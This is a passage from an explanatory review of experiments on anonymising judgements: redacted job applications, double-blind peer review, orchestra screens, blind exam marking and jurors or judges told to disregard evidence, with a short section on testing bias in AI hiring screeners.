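| Australia, 2016 | Over 2,100 public servants judging invented candidates | Random | Women lost slightly and men gained slightly | None, as there was no job |
| Canada, 2017 | 17 federal organisations | Random | Little change for minorities, a fall for others | Outside the trial |

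In the Dutch trials, minority candidates did as well as others at the job-offer stage even with their names visible, which suggests that any discrimination occurred mainly in choosing whom to interview. The researchers did not analyse job offers to women. In the German organisations, which had volunteered, anonymity removed discrimination where it had existed, blocked preferential treatment where that had existed, and made little difference where groups had already been treated equally. The organisations tried several ways of redacting applications. A standard form worked well once it had been designed, but blacking out details by hand was slow, costly and prone to error.

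The review also covers a small randomised trial with economists applying for postdoctoral jobs at a European research institution that had been trying to recruit more women. Anonymity lowered women's chances of an interview. It also appeared to change how much weight selectors gave to publications and other indicators of quality.

Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017) found something similar in Australia. In *Going blind to see more clearly*, they asked public servants to shortlist candidates for an imaginary senior post in their own agency. According to *Is "reverse discrimination" still a thing?*, a summary by the law firm Constangy, participants who could see the candidates' gender were 2.9 per cent more likely to pick the women and 3.2 per cent less likely to pick the men than participants who could not. They also favoured minority candidates. These effects are small, and people may be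 more careful to favour women in an exercise than in a real appointment. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Behavioural economics*, the government's behavioural economics team concluded that removing identifying details had not solved the shortage of women and minorities at senior levels.

The Canadian trial used real applications for federal jobs. With ordinary applications, 47.3 per cent of visible minorities and 48.7 per cent of other candidates passed the first screening, according to the Public Service Commission of Canada's *Anonymized Recruitment Pilot Project*. With anonymised applications, 46.0 per cent of visible minorities and 42.0 per cent of other candidates passed. Visible minorities went from 1.4 points behind to 4 points ahead, mostly because the other candidates did worse. When a member of parliament asked why they had, an official replied, "We don't really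 have an answer for that", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

One possible answer is that redaction hid identity but may also have removed details that helped candidates show they were qualified. If assessors became stricter with everyone as a result, visible minorities could have gained enough from anonymity to offset the loss, while other candidates had no such gain. The percentages are consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it.

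### Removing one fact and leaving the name

A redaction policy can also hide a single fact that tends to hurt a disadvantaged group while leaving group membership visible. In the United States, "ban the box" rules stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Supporters hope this will help people with records, who are disproportionately Black. J-PAL's *Changing resumes to reduce hiring discrimination* describes a US study that found more discrimination against Black applicants after such a rule took effect. The researchers suggest that employers who could no longer see individual records assumed Black applicants were more likely to have one, which is a form of statistical discrimination.

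Suppose an employer rejects everyone with a criminal record, and believes that 30 per cent of Black applicants and 15 per cent of white applicants have one. If the application form asks about records and these beliefs are accurate, 70 of every 100 Black applicants and 85 of every 100 white applicants pass. If the form no longer asks, the employer may decide to interview only people who seem to have less than a 25 per cent chance of having a record. It then interviews all the white applicants and none of the Black ones. Real employers are less mechanical, but the example shows how the policy harms Black applicants without a record, who lose the chance to prove it, and helps white applicants with a record, who benefit from the employer's assumptions.

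The French trial hid applicants' group but left employment gaps visible, and recruiters judged those gaps without knowing the circumstances behind them. Ban-the-box rules do the reverse by hiding criminal records while leaving the group visible, and employers then use stereotypes to guess who has a record. Neither result shows that hiding both would fail. An employer who removed names as well as criminal records would have much less basis for guessing who had a record, though remaining cues such as an address might still support a guess.

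### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once each trial's starting point is taken into account. The gap that an employer produces with identity visible has two parts:

gap with identity visible = gap based on the rest of the file + effect of seeing identity

Redaction removes the effect of seeing a candidate's identity. In France, minority candidates were 13 points behind on the rest of the file, and seeing who they were had narrowed that gap by almost 11 points. In Gothenburg, equally qualified applicants did about equally well once the forms were anonymous, whereas seeing a non-Western background had set applicants back by more than 8 points. Redaction worked as intended in both places, but it helped applicants with non-Western backgrounds in Gothenburg and harmed minority candidates in France.

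This is a problem for voluntary schemes, because the employers most willing to try redaction may be those already keen to recruit minorities, who have the least to gain from it. Gothenburg's districts also volunteered, but their personnel offices made that decision. The managers who chose the interviewees had no direct say, and 60 per cent of them disliked the procedure, which may be why the trial reached recruiters with ordinary prejudices. The comparison district's personnel office, by contrast, objected that anonymous applications would hinder its efforts to recruit a more diverse staff. J-PAL argues that compulsory schemes should be tested separately, because most firms in many countries discriminate.

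The trials also differed in what they left in the application. The French agency removed only the block of personal details at the top of the CV, so any gaps in the rest remained visible. Gothenburg replaced the whole application with a form, and meeting the advertised education requirement then counted for more. A form leaves fewer residual cues and less room for interpretation, but it discards real merits. Åslund and Nordström Skans give the example of an immigrant with a degree from a prestigious university and an international career, who looks less impressive when the form hides where they studied and worked.

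Even the Gothenburg forms were not fully anonymous. About 11 per cent named a place of education, some applicants telephoned the manager, and managers recognised some of the candidates. The main results held when the researchers left out applications with signs of leaks. Applicants with Swedish degrees gained more from anonymity than those with foreign degrees, perhaps because managers could sometimes tell from the description of a degree that it was foreign.

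The interview reveals most of what redaction has hidden. Non-Western applicants in Gothenburg may have lost their gains at that point, whereas women kept theirs, as did women who faced male recruiters in France. For these women, the main obstacle seems to have been getting an interview. Redaction at the screening stage cannot guarantee that more interviews will lead to more job offers, and a trial that counts only interviews may overstate its effect on hiring.

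### What carries over to an AI screener

The direction of the existing bias should matter as much for a language model as for a recruiter. If a model scores women's applications higher than it would with all signs of gender removed, redaction will lower women's scores. An employer can check for this before choosing a policy by comparing the model's scores with those from a copy of the model that sees only redacted applications.

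Redaction could also remove allowances that an AI model makes, if the model treats an employment gap more leniently when the file explains it. To check, the employer could submit the same application with and without the gap, and with and without the candidate's address or family circumstances. If the allowance is real and justified, the employer can replace it with a rule for everyone, such as ignoring breaks of up to two years. Maria Keller would then get fair treatment for her career break even if her file didn't show that she is a woman. The rule would be less precise than a good recruiter's judgement, since it would also excuse breaks that reflected poor performance.

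When the criminal record is missing from an application, a model could also use the applicant's name or address to guess whether they have one, as employers in the US study apparently did. The employers' behaviour doesn't prove that a model would do the same. The safest test is again to compare decisions on the same files with the criminal record included, with it removed, and with both the record and the name removed.

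Other findings depend on who is doing the recruiting. In France, male recruiters favoured men and female recruiters favoured women, and the two tendencies partly cancelled out across the labour market. A language model has no sex or age to share with an applicant, but it may still be biased. If thousands of employers use the same model with similar instructions, that bias will recur in all their decisions instead of averaging out. Self-selection may also matter less, because an employer's goodwill towards minorities affects decisions made with a model only if the employer expresses it in the prompt, in further training or in how it uses the scores. A result from volunteer firms may therefore apply more widely if other firms use the same model in the same way.

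Anonymising applications can also affect who applies. Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026), in *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, ran a large online experiment in which some participants acted as recruiters for a coding task and others decided whether to apply. Hiding gender and age led more people who did not fit the stereotype of a good candidate to apply. The labour market was simulated and the recruiters were human. An employer using an AI screener could produce the same effect only if it told applicants about the redaction and they believed it.

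## Blinded peer review, auditions and exam marking

Reviewers of scientific papers, orchestra juries and examiners judge a piece of work, and in principle they need to know nothing about who produced it, whereas a recruiter reading an anonymised CV still has to judge a person from a summary of their life. Peer review, auditions and exam marking also allow cleaner experiments, because several people can judge the same paper or exam script, some with the name and some without.

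### Reviewers who can see the author's name

Journals and conferences send submitted papers to other researchers, who recommend whether to accept them. In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is, which makes it a form of redaction.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) ran something close to a paired test with a single manuscript. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. The manuscript named only Smith for some reviewers, only Inoua for others, and neither for the rest. The table covers the 313 reviewers whose invitations had not named an author.

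| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Compared with the blinded manuscript, showing Inoua's name raised the rejection rate by 17 percentage points and showing Smith's lowered it by 26, which accounts for the 43-point gap. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although everyone had the same data. The name changed how they read the paper, so its influence is hard to subtract afterwards.

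The experiment used only one paper and one pair of authors, so it cannot separate the effect of fame from that of anything else the two names suggest, such as nationality. The names also affected who agreed to review. Of those who replied to the invitation, 38.5 per cent accepted when it named Smith and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. Those who accepted after seeing Inoua's name judged the paper more leniently, and when they were included, the version naming Inoua no longer did significantly worse than the anonymous one.

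In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) report an experiment on the 500 papers under consideration at a computer science conference. They split the reviewers at random into two groups of 121 and gave each paper two reviewers who could see who wrote it and two who could not. They then used each paper's average score from the blind reviewers, along with facts about its authors, to predict the other reviewers' recommendations. Among papers with the same blind score, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63, an author at a top university by 1.58, and an author at a top technology company by 2.10. If a paper would otherwise have a 25 per cent chance of a positive recommendation, a famous author or one at a top university raises that chance to about 35 per cent, and one at a top company raises it to about 41 per cent.

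Tomkins and colleagues could not assign authors to papers at random, so their result depends on how well the blind scores measure quality. Two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38, which gives the average of their scores a reliability of about 0.55. If famous authors really write better papers, then in a simple linear model, adjusting for that average removes only about 55 per cent of the true difference in quality, and the rest looks like favouritism.

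Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, simulated this problem and others. They found that when no bias existed, the conference's statistical test could still report one at least half the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. They also objected that reviewers had seen authors' names while bidding for papers, so the two groups may have reviewed papers for different reasons. They took no position on whether the reviewers were biased. The conference switched to double-blind review the following year.

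Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal*, avoided both problems at a neuroscience conference. Each of the 657 submissions went to two blind and two non-blind reviewers, chosen at random from the relevant subfields, and Uchida compared the two pairs' scores for each paper. Showing names raised the average score of senior researchers' papers from 5.92 to 6.26 on a ten-point scale, but left that of students' papers almost unchanged (5.74 without names and 5.73 with them). Students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to be accepted than comparable senior applicants if the conference had used only the non-blind scores, and 1 point less likely if it had used only the blind scores. Blinding also shrank the gap in scores between the top 20 institutions and the rest by about 30 per cent, though this estimate is less certain.

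Uchida also compared the papers that blind scores would have admitted with those that non-blind scores would have admitted. Five years later, the two groups had about as many citations as each other, and the data rule out an average loss from blinding of more than about five citations per paper. If reviewers had been using names as an accurate guide to quality, hiding them should have made the selection worse. In a second experiment at the same conference, reviewers gave their expectations about each paper. The results suggested that reviewers had marked students down partly because they underestimated students' papers and partly because they expected students to give less engaging talks. These expectations did not explain the preference for top institutions.

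### Larger trials and conflicting results

In the largest trial at a journal, reviewers for *Functional Ecology* assessed 1,432 papers between 2019 and 2022. The journal required all authors to submit anonymised papers, then added a title page with the authors' details to a random half, according to *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial* (2023), a summary from the British Ecological Society. Fox and colleagues (2023) report in *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* that authors from richer and English-speaking countries did much better than others when reviewers knew who they were, and about as well as others when reviewers didn't. Blinding also lowered ratings on average, as it did at Uchida's conference.

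Hilda Bastian is more cautious in PLOS Blogs' *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review*. Fox and colleagues were editors of the journal, and Bastian could find no analysis plan written in advance. They counted a paper as successful if the editors invited a revision or rejected it but allowed a new version. When Bastian looked only at invitations to revise, one of the effects of prestige was no longer statistically significant. Most of the ten randomised journal trials she lists found no effect from hiding names. Several of those were small, and some of the larger ones were designed to measure review quality instead of bias.

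The direction of the bias also varies between settings, so the effect of blinding can vary too, as it can with job applications. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025), at least three reviewers who saw authors' names and three who did not assessed each of 530 conference submissions. Reviewers who saw names favoured senior co-authors and disfavoured Asian first authors, but they also favoured first authors who were doctoral students, a group that lost out at Uchida's conference.

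The evidence on gender is weaker than the evidence on prestige. Neither Uchida nor Fox and colleagues found that blinding significantly changed the gap between men and women. At the computer science conference, having a woman among the authors multiplied the odds of a positive review by 0.78, an estimate that could easily be due to chance. Tomkins and colleagues then combined this estimate with earlier studies and found a significant disadvantage for women overall, but some of those studies only compared journals before and after a policy change. In the trial by Pleskac and colleagues, male first authors scored slightly higher under both systems, and their lead was larger when reviewers could not see names.

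Disagreement between reviewers has more influence on which papers succeed than blinding does. Only 40 per cent of the top-rated submissions in Pleskac and colleagues' trial were the same under blind and non-blind review. Pleskac told INFORMS (2025), the study's publisher, that variation between reviewers was "by far the strongest effect" and suggested choosing among the best submissions by lottery. Uchida estimates that switching from non-blind to blind scores would have replaced about 30 per cent of the accepted papers. About 25 of those 30 percentage points came from differences between individual reviewers, which would also have arisen under a single system.

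### How often reviewers identify the author

An anonymized paper still has a topic, a method and a list of references, which are residual cues to who wrote it. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers at three software conferences whether they thought they knew who an author was and, if so, to name one.

| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
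|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that named an author correctly | 9.8% | 25.6% | 19.1% |
| Share of reviews with a guess that were right | 72.1% | 85.3% | 74.1% |
| Papers on which at least one reviewer was right | 24.6% | 50.0% | 44.1% |

Most reviewers did not guess, but those who did were usually right. Reviewers who considered themselves experts on the topic guessed more often than others but were no more accurate overall. The last row matters most to an author, because one reviewer who recognises the work can sway a discussion.

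At ASE, reviewers said they based their guesses on the paper's topic 75 times, on references to earlier work, data or code 31 times, on a previous draft they had read 21 times, and on a talk three times. Authors can hardly hide their topic, though they can hide a link to their own code. At PLDI, 13 per cent of the papers attracted 40 per cent of the guesses, so checking the anonymisation of those papers more carefully would have helped considerably.

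Papers were sometimes more likely to be accepted when reviewers had correctly guessed who wrote them, but this does not prove that recognition helped them. PLDI accepted 22.3 per cent of papers with at least one correct guess, 6.8 per cent of those with no guess and 25.0 per cent of those on which every guess was wrong. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers who liked a paper were more willing to attribute it to someone they had heard of. At ASE, guessing made no difference to acceptance.

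Preprints, the versions of papers that authors post online before review, make authors much easier to identify. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, banned authors from posting them shortly before and during review until February 2024. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) found that the share of published papers with a preprint available during review rose from 19.9 per cent in 2023 to 47.8 per cent in 2025. The share was 52 per cent at the 50 institutions that publish most and 36 per cent at those ranked below 250th. Reviewers who knew the authors gave higher scores to papers from the leading institutions, but not to papers from elsewhere. The study did not randomise which reviewers knew the authors, so the higher scores may partly reflect better papers.

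Language models could make identifying authors even easier. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a model a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors from the same field. The model ranked the true author first 42 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected from chance. Twenty human researchers scored 11 per cent on a similar task, which is worse than chance and so a poor benchmark. The models were old because the test required papers published after their training. A reviewer with a current model and web access could probably do better, but would still need a shortlist that included the true author.

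### Whether a leaky blind still works

If reviewers recognise an author in a quarter of reviews, as they did at OOPSLA, and then behave exactly as if they had seen the name, blinding keeps three-quarters of its average effect. It keeps less if reviewers mostly recognise the famous authors whose names would have influenced them most. The preprint figures suggest this is a real risk, since the institutions with the most to gain from recognition also post the most preprints.

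Imperfect blinding nevertheless changed decisions in these experiments. Uchida's main results held after leaving out papers that reviewers could have found online, and also after leaving out reviews by people who had correctly guessed who wrote the paper. Bastian reports that at *Functional Ecology*, 53 per cent of the reviewers who received anonymous papers in the first two years tried to guess who had written them, yet the advantage of authors from richer countries disappeared. A reviewer who suspects that a paper comes from a famous laboratory may also be less influenced than one who has read it on the title page, though none of these trials tested this directly.

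Anonymity can help even when it is voluntary. *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities* (Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2023) examines a policy that encouraged authors to anonymise their submissions without requiring it. Acceptances rose by 5.6 per cent for authors with little prestige and fell by 4.6 per cent for those with moderate prestige. The change for the most prestigious authors was too small to distinguish from chance. Fox and colleagues expect less from optional schemes, because the authors who gain most from being known are the least likely to hide their names.

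### Orchestra auditions

The best-known evidence for blinding comes from orchestra auditions. From the 1970s, many American orchestras put a screen between the jury and the musician, and some laid carpet so that the sound of shoes would not reveal a candidate's sex. For *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) collected records from eight major orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians in 588 audition rounds between the late 1950s and 1995.

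Orchestras did not introduce screens at random, and the musicians who entered screened auditions may have differed from those who entered open ones. For example, if screens encouraged more women with little experience to apply, women's average success could fall even as juries became fairer. Goldin and Rouse therefore followed musicians who had auditioned both ways and compared how much the screen changed women's chances with how much it changed men's.

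In an earlier version of the paper, Goldin and Rouse (1997) reported that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50 per cent in relative terms (for example, from 20 to 30 per cent), and her chance of winning the final round severalfold. They also estimated that screens could explain 30 to 55 per cent of the increase since 1970 in women's share of new hires. In the abstract of the published paper, they acknowledged that some of their estimates had large standard errors and that one persistent effect ran in the opposite direction, but concluded that the weight of the evidence still favoured screens.

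The 50 per cent figure became famous without these qualifications. In 2019 the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that the data were too noisy for strong conclusions. Hot Air (2019), a political blog, quotes him as saying that nobody should put such a figure in a conclusion without its standard error, and that the standard errors here were large. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, another critic pointed to the Australian shortlisting exercise, in which hiding gender slightly hurt women's chances. That result does not contradict the orchestra study, because juries in the 1960s may well have been biased against women.

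The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) accepts Gelman's criticism as fair, but points out that noisy data do not show that screens had no effect or that orchestras did not discriminate. Goldin replied that the figure comes from comparing the same people across auditions, which addresses the concern that different musicians entered auditions with and without screens. It does not make the estimate more precise, because the comparison uses only part of the data. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that screens helped women in some rounds, but poor evidence of how much they helped.

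### Exam marking

Schools often have two marks for the same pupil, one from a teacher who knows the pupil and one from an examiner who does not. A difference between them could come from the teacher's bias or from the pupil's own behaviour. Lavy (2008), in *Do Gender Stereotypes Reduce Girls' or Boys' Human Capital Outcomes?*, used the Israeli school-leaving system, in which pupils take a school exam marked by their own teacher and a similar state exam marked anonymously. Compared with the anonymous marks, teachers' marks were less favourable to boys than to girls in every subject. The size of the gap varied with the teacher's characteristics, which Lavy took as a sign that the gap came from teachers' behaviour and not from pupils'.

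A gap of this kind may have causes other than teacher bias. Suppose girls average 72 in a school exam marked by their teachers and 68 in an anonymously marked state exam, while boys average 66 in both. Teachers appear to favour girls by 4 points, but girls may have prepared better for the school exam, or they may do less well under the pressure of a state exam. The two exams may also reward different skills. If any of these explains the gap, it would remain even if the same anonymous examiner had marked both exams.

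Teachers also know more about their pupils than one exam can reveal. A teacher who has read a pupil's essays all year may give credit for an unclear answer because the pupil has explained the point correctly before. If girls' work during the year was better on average, this would raise their marks more than boys', even if the teacher held no beliefs about girls as a group. The teacher's mark could then be a better measure of what the pupil knows, but it would be wrong if the mark is supposed to cover only what the pupil wrote on the day. Whether the blind mark is the right standard therefore depends on what the mark is for.

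To avoid comparing different exams, Hinnerich, Höglin and Johannesson (2011), in *Are Boys Discriminated in Swedish High Schools?*, took a random sample of national tests in Swedish that the pupils' own teachers had marked and had the same answers marked again without names. The blind marks were 13 per cent lower on average, but they fell by about as much for girls as for boys, so teachers had apparently been generous to everyone. The estimated bias against boys was close to zero, with a margin of error of 4.5 per cent of the average mark either way. In a later study of pupils with foreign backgrounds, the same researchers found that teachers were more generous to pupils with a Swedish background.

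In *Discrimination in Grading*, Hanna and Linden (2012) also removed the teacher's knowledge of the pupil, by recruiting teachers in India to mark exams by children they did not know. They randomly assigned an age, gender and caste to the cover sheet of each copy, so these details were unrelated to the quality of the answers. Exams labelled as lower caste received marks 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations below those labelled as high caste, which would be about 0.5 to 1.2 points if the standard deviation were 15 points. Hanna and Linden found no bias by gender. The caste gap was larger among the exams that teachers marked first, when they were still unsure how to apply the marking scheme. This fits statistical discrimination better than dislike of lower-caste pupils.

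| Study | What differs between the marks being compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lavy | The exam, the marker and knowledge of the pupil | Teachers' marks favoured girls |
| Hinnerich, Höglin and Johannesson | The marker and knowledge of the pupil | Teachers were more generous, equally to girls and boys |
| Hanna and Linden | Only the details on the cover sheet | Slightly lower marks for lower castes, no gender gap |

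The three results come from different countries, so differences in method cannot explain all of the variation between them. Only Hanna and Linden's experiment isolates the effect of the label. But its markers had never met the children, so it leaves out the effects of friendship, irritation and memories of bad behaviour, which matter in real classrooms. A school that wants to know whether its own teachers are biased would learn more from having a sample of its scripts re-marked without names, as the Swedish researchers did. Handwritten scripts would have to be typed first, since handwriting may suggest a pupil's gender.

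### Where blinding works best

Reviewers most often recognised authors by their topic. Examiners and orchestra juries can remove this cue by having every pupil answer the same question or every violinist play the same passage, which leaves much less to identify them by. Typed answers to set questions are therefore easier to anonymise than coursework on a subject the pupil chose, and both are easier to anonymise than a CV.

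Blinding also loses less when the work contains everything the judge needs. Uchida's blind reviewers had only a two-page summary of each paper and still chose as well as reviewers who knew the author. An examiner with a clear marking scheme needs even less. Recruiters in the French trial lost useful information, because an address could help explain a gap between jobs. In a couple of cases at ASE, learning who the authors were also helped reviewers understand what a paper contributed. The chair at PLDI handled requests for names individually and revealed them only when a reviewer could not assess the work without them. Blinding by default, with rare exceptions like these, loses little useful information.

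The judges should also finish deciding before they learn who produced the work. At the conference Tomkins and colleagues studied, all the reviewers could see the authors' names during the final discussion, so the names could still affect the decision despite the blind scores from the first stage.

Blinding cannot correct a standard that favours one group. Gates Foundation reviewers assessed grant proposals without names from 2008 to 2017, but Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray found in *Is Blinded Review Enough* that women still received significantly lower scores. The applicants' previous record did not explain the gap, but the gap was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the wording of titles and descriptions. If that wording had little to do with the quality of the science, the reviewers were rewarding a style of writing, which they could do without knowing or guessing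 anyone's gender.

The same difficulty arises when one biased judgement feeds into another. If interviewers systematically score men too highly, the manager who makes the final choice can't correct the scores without knowing each candidate's gender. The University of Amsterdam's *Bias is not colour blind* (2025) describes three experiments in which hiring managers had to decide whether to use such information, and reports that fear of appearing biased often kept them from using it. Similarly, if a university selects applicants on their teachers' marks, removing names from the applications would not undo any favouritism in those marks, but blind marking at the school could have prevented it.

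## Experiments on people told to disregard what they know

Jurors often hear information that should have been kept from them. For example, a witness may mention the defendant's criminal record, and the judge then tells the jurors to disregard it. Lawyers call evidence that jurors may not use inadmissible. American courts generally presume that jurors follow instructions to disregard it.

Psychologists have tested this presumption since the 1950s, mostly on mock jurors, who are volunteers giving a verdict on an invented case. Many of these experiments include a group that never heard the evidence, as a blinded baseline.

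### Mock jurors

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured, and an instruction to ignore it did not remove the effect. Steblay and colleagues called the remaining influence small but "quite robust", in a passage quoted in Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025). When the evidence favoured the prosecution, instructions worked less well if the judge gave no reason, or said only that the police had obtained the evidence illegally.

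*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes two experiments that show how much the reason for disregarding information can matter. Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave students a weak murder case and, in some versions, a wiretapped call in which the defendant incriminated himself. Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt had an accomplice criticise a teaching assistant, then asked students to rate how nice the assistant was from one to ten. The last column of the table divides the effect that remained after the instruction to disregard by the effect without any instruction.

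| Information and reason for ignoring it | Never heard it | Heard it, free to use it | Told to ignore it | Influence remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap, illegally obtained | 24% convicted | 79% | 55% | 56% |
| Wiretap, inaudible | 24% convicted | 79% | 24% | 0% |
| Criticism, "I probably shouldn't have told you" | 9.33 | 6.58 | 6.71 | 95% |
| Criticism, meant for someone else | 9.33 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 45% |

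The instructions worked best when they gave people grounds to think the information was wrong. An employer cannot do this with Maria Keller's gender, because she is a woman. It can say that gender does not predict how well someone manages a payroll, but neither experiment tested that kind of reason. The wiretap figures may also overstate the instruction's effect, because jurors who were free to use the call had heard the judge overrule an objection to it. Steblay and colleagues found that evidence carries extra weight when a judge admits it over an objection.

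Telling people why they should disregard information does not always help. Wistrich and colleagues cite an experiment by Kerri Pickel in which an instruction with a legal explanation worked worse than one without. The type of evidence also matters. *Jurors Responses Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (Karam and Warner, 2009) reports two experiments in which mock jurors managed to ignore neutral inadmissible evidence but not unusual inadmissible evidence.

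Telling people to disregard information can even increase its influence. In an early study of 30 mock juries, the average award to the victim was $33,000 when juries learned that the careless driver had no insurance, $37,000 when they learned that he was insured, and $46,000 when they were also told to disregard his insurance. With only about ten juries in each group, the exact amounts are unreliable, but several later studies also found that such instructions increased the bias.

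### Sitting judges

Judges have legal training and know why the rules exclude certain evidence, so they might do better than jurors. Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 judges at five judicial conferences. For each invented case, some judges read a version without the inadmissible information and others read a version with it. Those who read the information either ruled on whether it was admissible or were reminded that it was not. The last column covers only judges who had to ignore the information, so it leaves out those who ruled it admissible.

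| Decision | Information to ignore | Judges who never saw it | Judges who had to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for a lost arm | Settlement demand of $175,000 | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Damages for a lost arm | Settlement demand of $10 million | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Contract dispute | Plaintiff's private admission to his lawyer | 55.6% found for him | 29.2% |
| Sexual assault | Complainant's sexual history | 49.1% convicted | 20.0% |
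| Damages for an injured arm | Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Drug sentence | Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Legality of a car search | What the search found | 23.9% found it justified | 27.7% |
| Armed robbery | Unlawfully obtained confession | 17.7% convicted | 20.7% |

The information influenced judges in every case except the last two, although the effect of the fraud convictions was only marginally significant. A few very large awards inflate the average damages, but the median award still fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one. The comparisons in the contract and sexual assault cases leave out the judges who admitted the evidence, which could have distorted the results. With those judges included, 28 per cent found for the plaintiff in the contract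 case and 17 per cent convicted in the sexual assault case, so their exclusion does not explain the gaps.

The judges might have been able to ignore the information but unwilling to. A judge who thinks a defendant innocent may acquit him even if the rules exclude evidence about the complainant's past. Unwillingness would not explain the effect of the settlement demands, however, because no ordinary idea of justice calls for awarding a man less for his injured arm because he asked for less. Some judges seemed to recognise that ignoring information is difficult. Several wrote on the contract questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case, and one added an answer box labelled "recuse self" and ticked it.

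In the two cases where judges apparently succeeded in disregarding what they knew, the samples were too small to rule out a modest influence on their decisions. The search experiment had an 87 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting one of 10. Still, the judges were clearly much less affected than in the contract and assault cases.

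Wistrich and colleagues offer several possible explanations. When judges decide whether a police officer's claim to have smelled drugs justifies a search, they may use a rule of thumb that doesn't depend on what the officer found. In the robbery case, they may have compensated for knowing about the confession by demanding stronger proof. They may also take more care over rulings that a higher court is likely to review. If the first explanation is right, recruiters should find it easier to disregard gender when they have fixed criteria for each part of an application, though the experiments did not test this.

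The researchers mainly proposed keeping the information away from whoever decides the case. One judge would handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence, and another would conduct the trial. This redacts information by dividing up the work. Gothenburg's personnel staff similarly kept the full applications from the managers choosing whom to interview.

### Why disregarding is difficult

People may not want to disregard information that seems useful, and some resist being told how to think, a response psychologists call reactance. Trying to suppress a thought can also keep it in mind. In one experiment, students told not to think of a white bear thought of one more than once a minute.

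Neither problem would matter much if people could recall the information without using it. Sklansky argues in a 2013 *Stanford Law Review* article that jurors cannot forget on command, but that judges only ask them to leave evidence out of their reasoning. He adds that all legal decision-making assumes people can do this to some extent. The wiretap experiment partly supports him, since even the less effective instruction cut convictions from 79 to 55 per cent.

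Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was, shows why it is hard to disregard a fact that has changed how people see the other facts. Once people know the outcome, the facts that pointed towards it seem more important. The car search tested this bias. Of the judges who knew that the police had found ten pounds of methamphetamine, 27.7 per cent decided that the search had been justified beforehand, against 23.9 per cent of judges who did not know the outcome. Such a small difference is unusual, because almost all other experiments on hindsight find a clear bias.

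A related difficulty, known as the curse of knowledge, is imagining the view of someone who does not know what you know. In 1990 the psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out well-known tunes on a table and predict how often listeners would recognise them. The tappers, who could hear the melody in their heads, expected listeners to recognise about half of the tunes, but the listeners identified 3 out of 120. A recruiter who tries to imagine reading Maria Keller's application without knowing her gender faces a similar task.

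People who try to correct for a bias they suspect in themselves have to rely on their own theory of how it works, which may be wrong. In *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts*, Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981) found that inadmissible evidence in a defendant's favour made mock jurors less likely to convict, while inadmissible evidence against the defendant had no significant effect. Yet jurors who heard the damaging evidence thought it had influenced them, and those who heard the helpful evidence thought it had not. If they had corrected their verdicts based on these beliefs, they would have adjusted for an influence that was probably absent and failed to adjust for the real one.

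People told to disregard evidence can also overcorrect. Wistrich and colleagues cite several studies in which jurors told to ignore evidence against one side favoured that side more than jurors who had never heard the evidence. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) may be a recent example. The study tried to strengthen the instruction in a murder case where jurors learned of the defendant's old conviction. The judge explained why old convictions are a poor guide, and the defence lawyer questioned the prosecution's motives for raising this one. The jurors also promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence and wrote advice for future jurors.

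In a trial with 624 participants, the odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times higher with the ordinary instruction than with this package. But the old conviction had little effect on verdicts even when nobody objected to it, raising the odds by a factor of only 1.05. Jurors who received the package convicted less often than those who had never heard about the conviction, so the package may have made jurors more lenient without helping them disregard it. The evidence is weak, because conviction rates did not differ significantly across the four groups overall, and the package's advantage over the ordinary instruction was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

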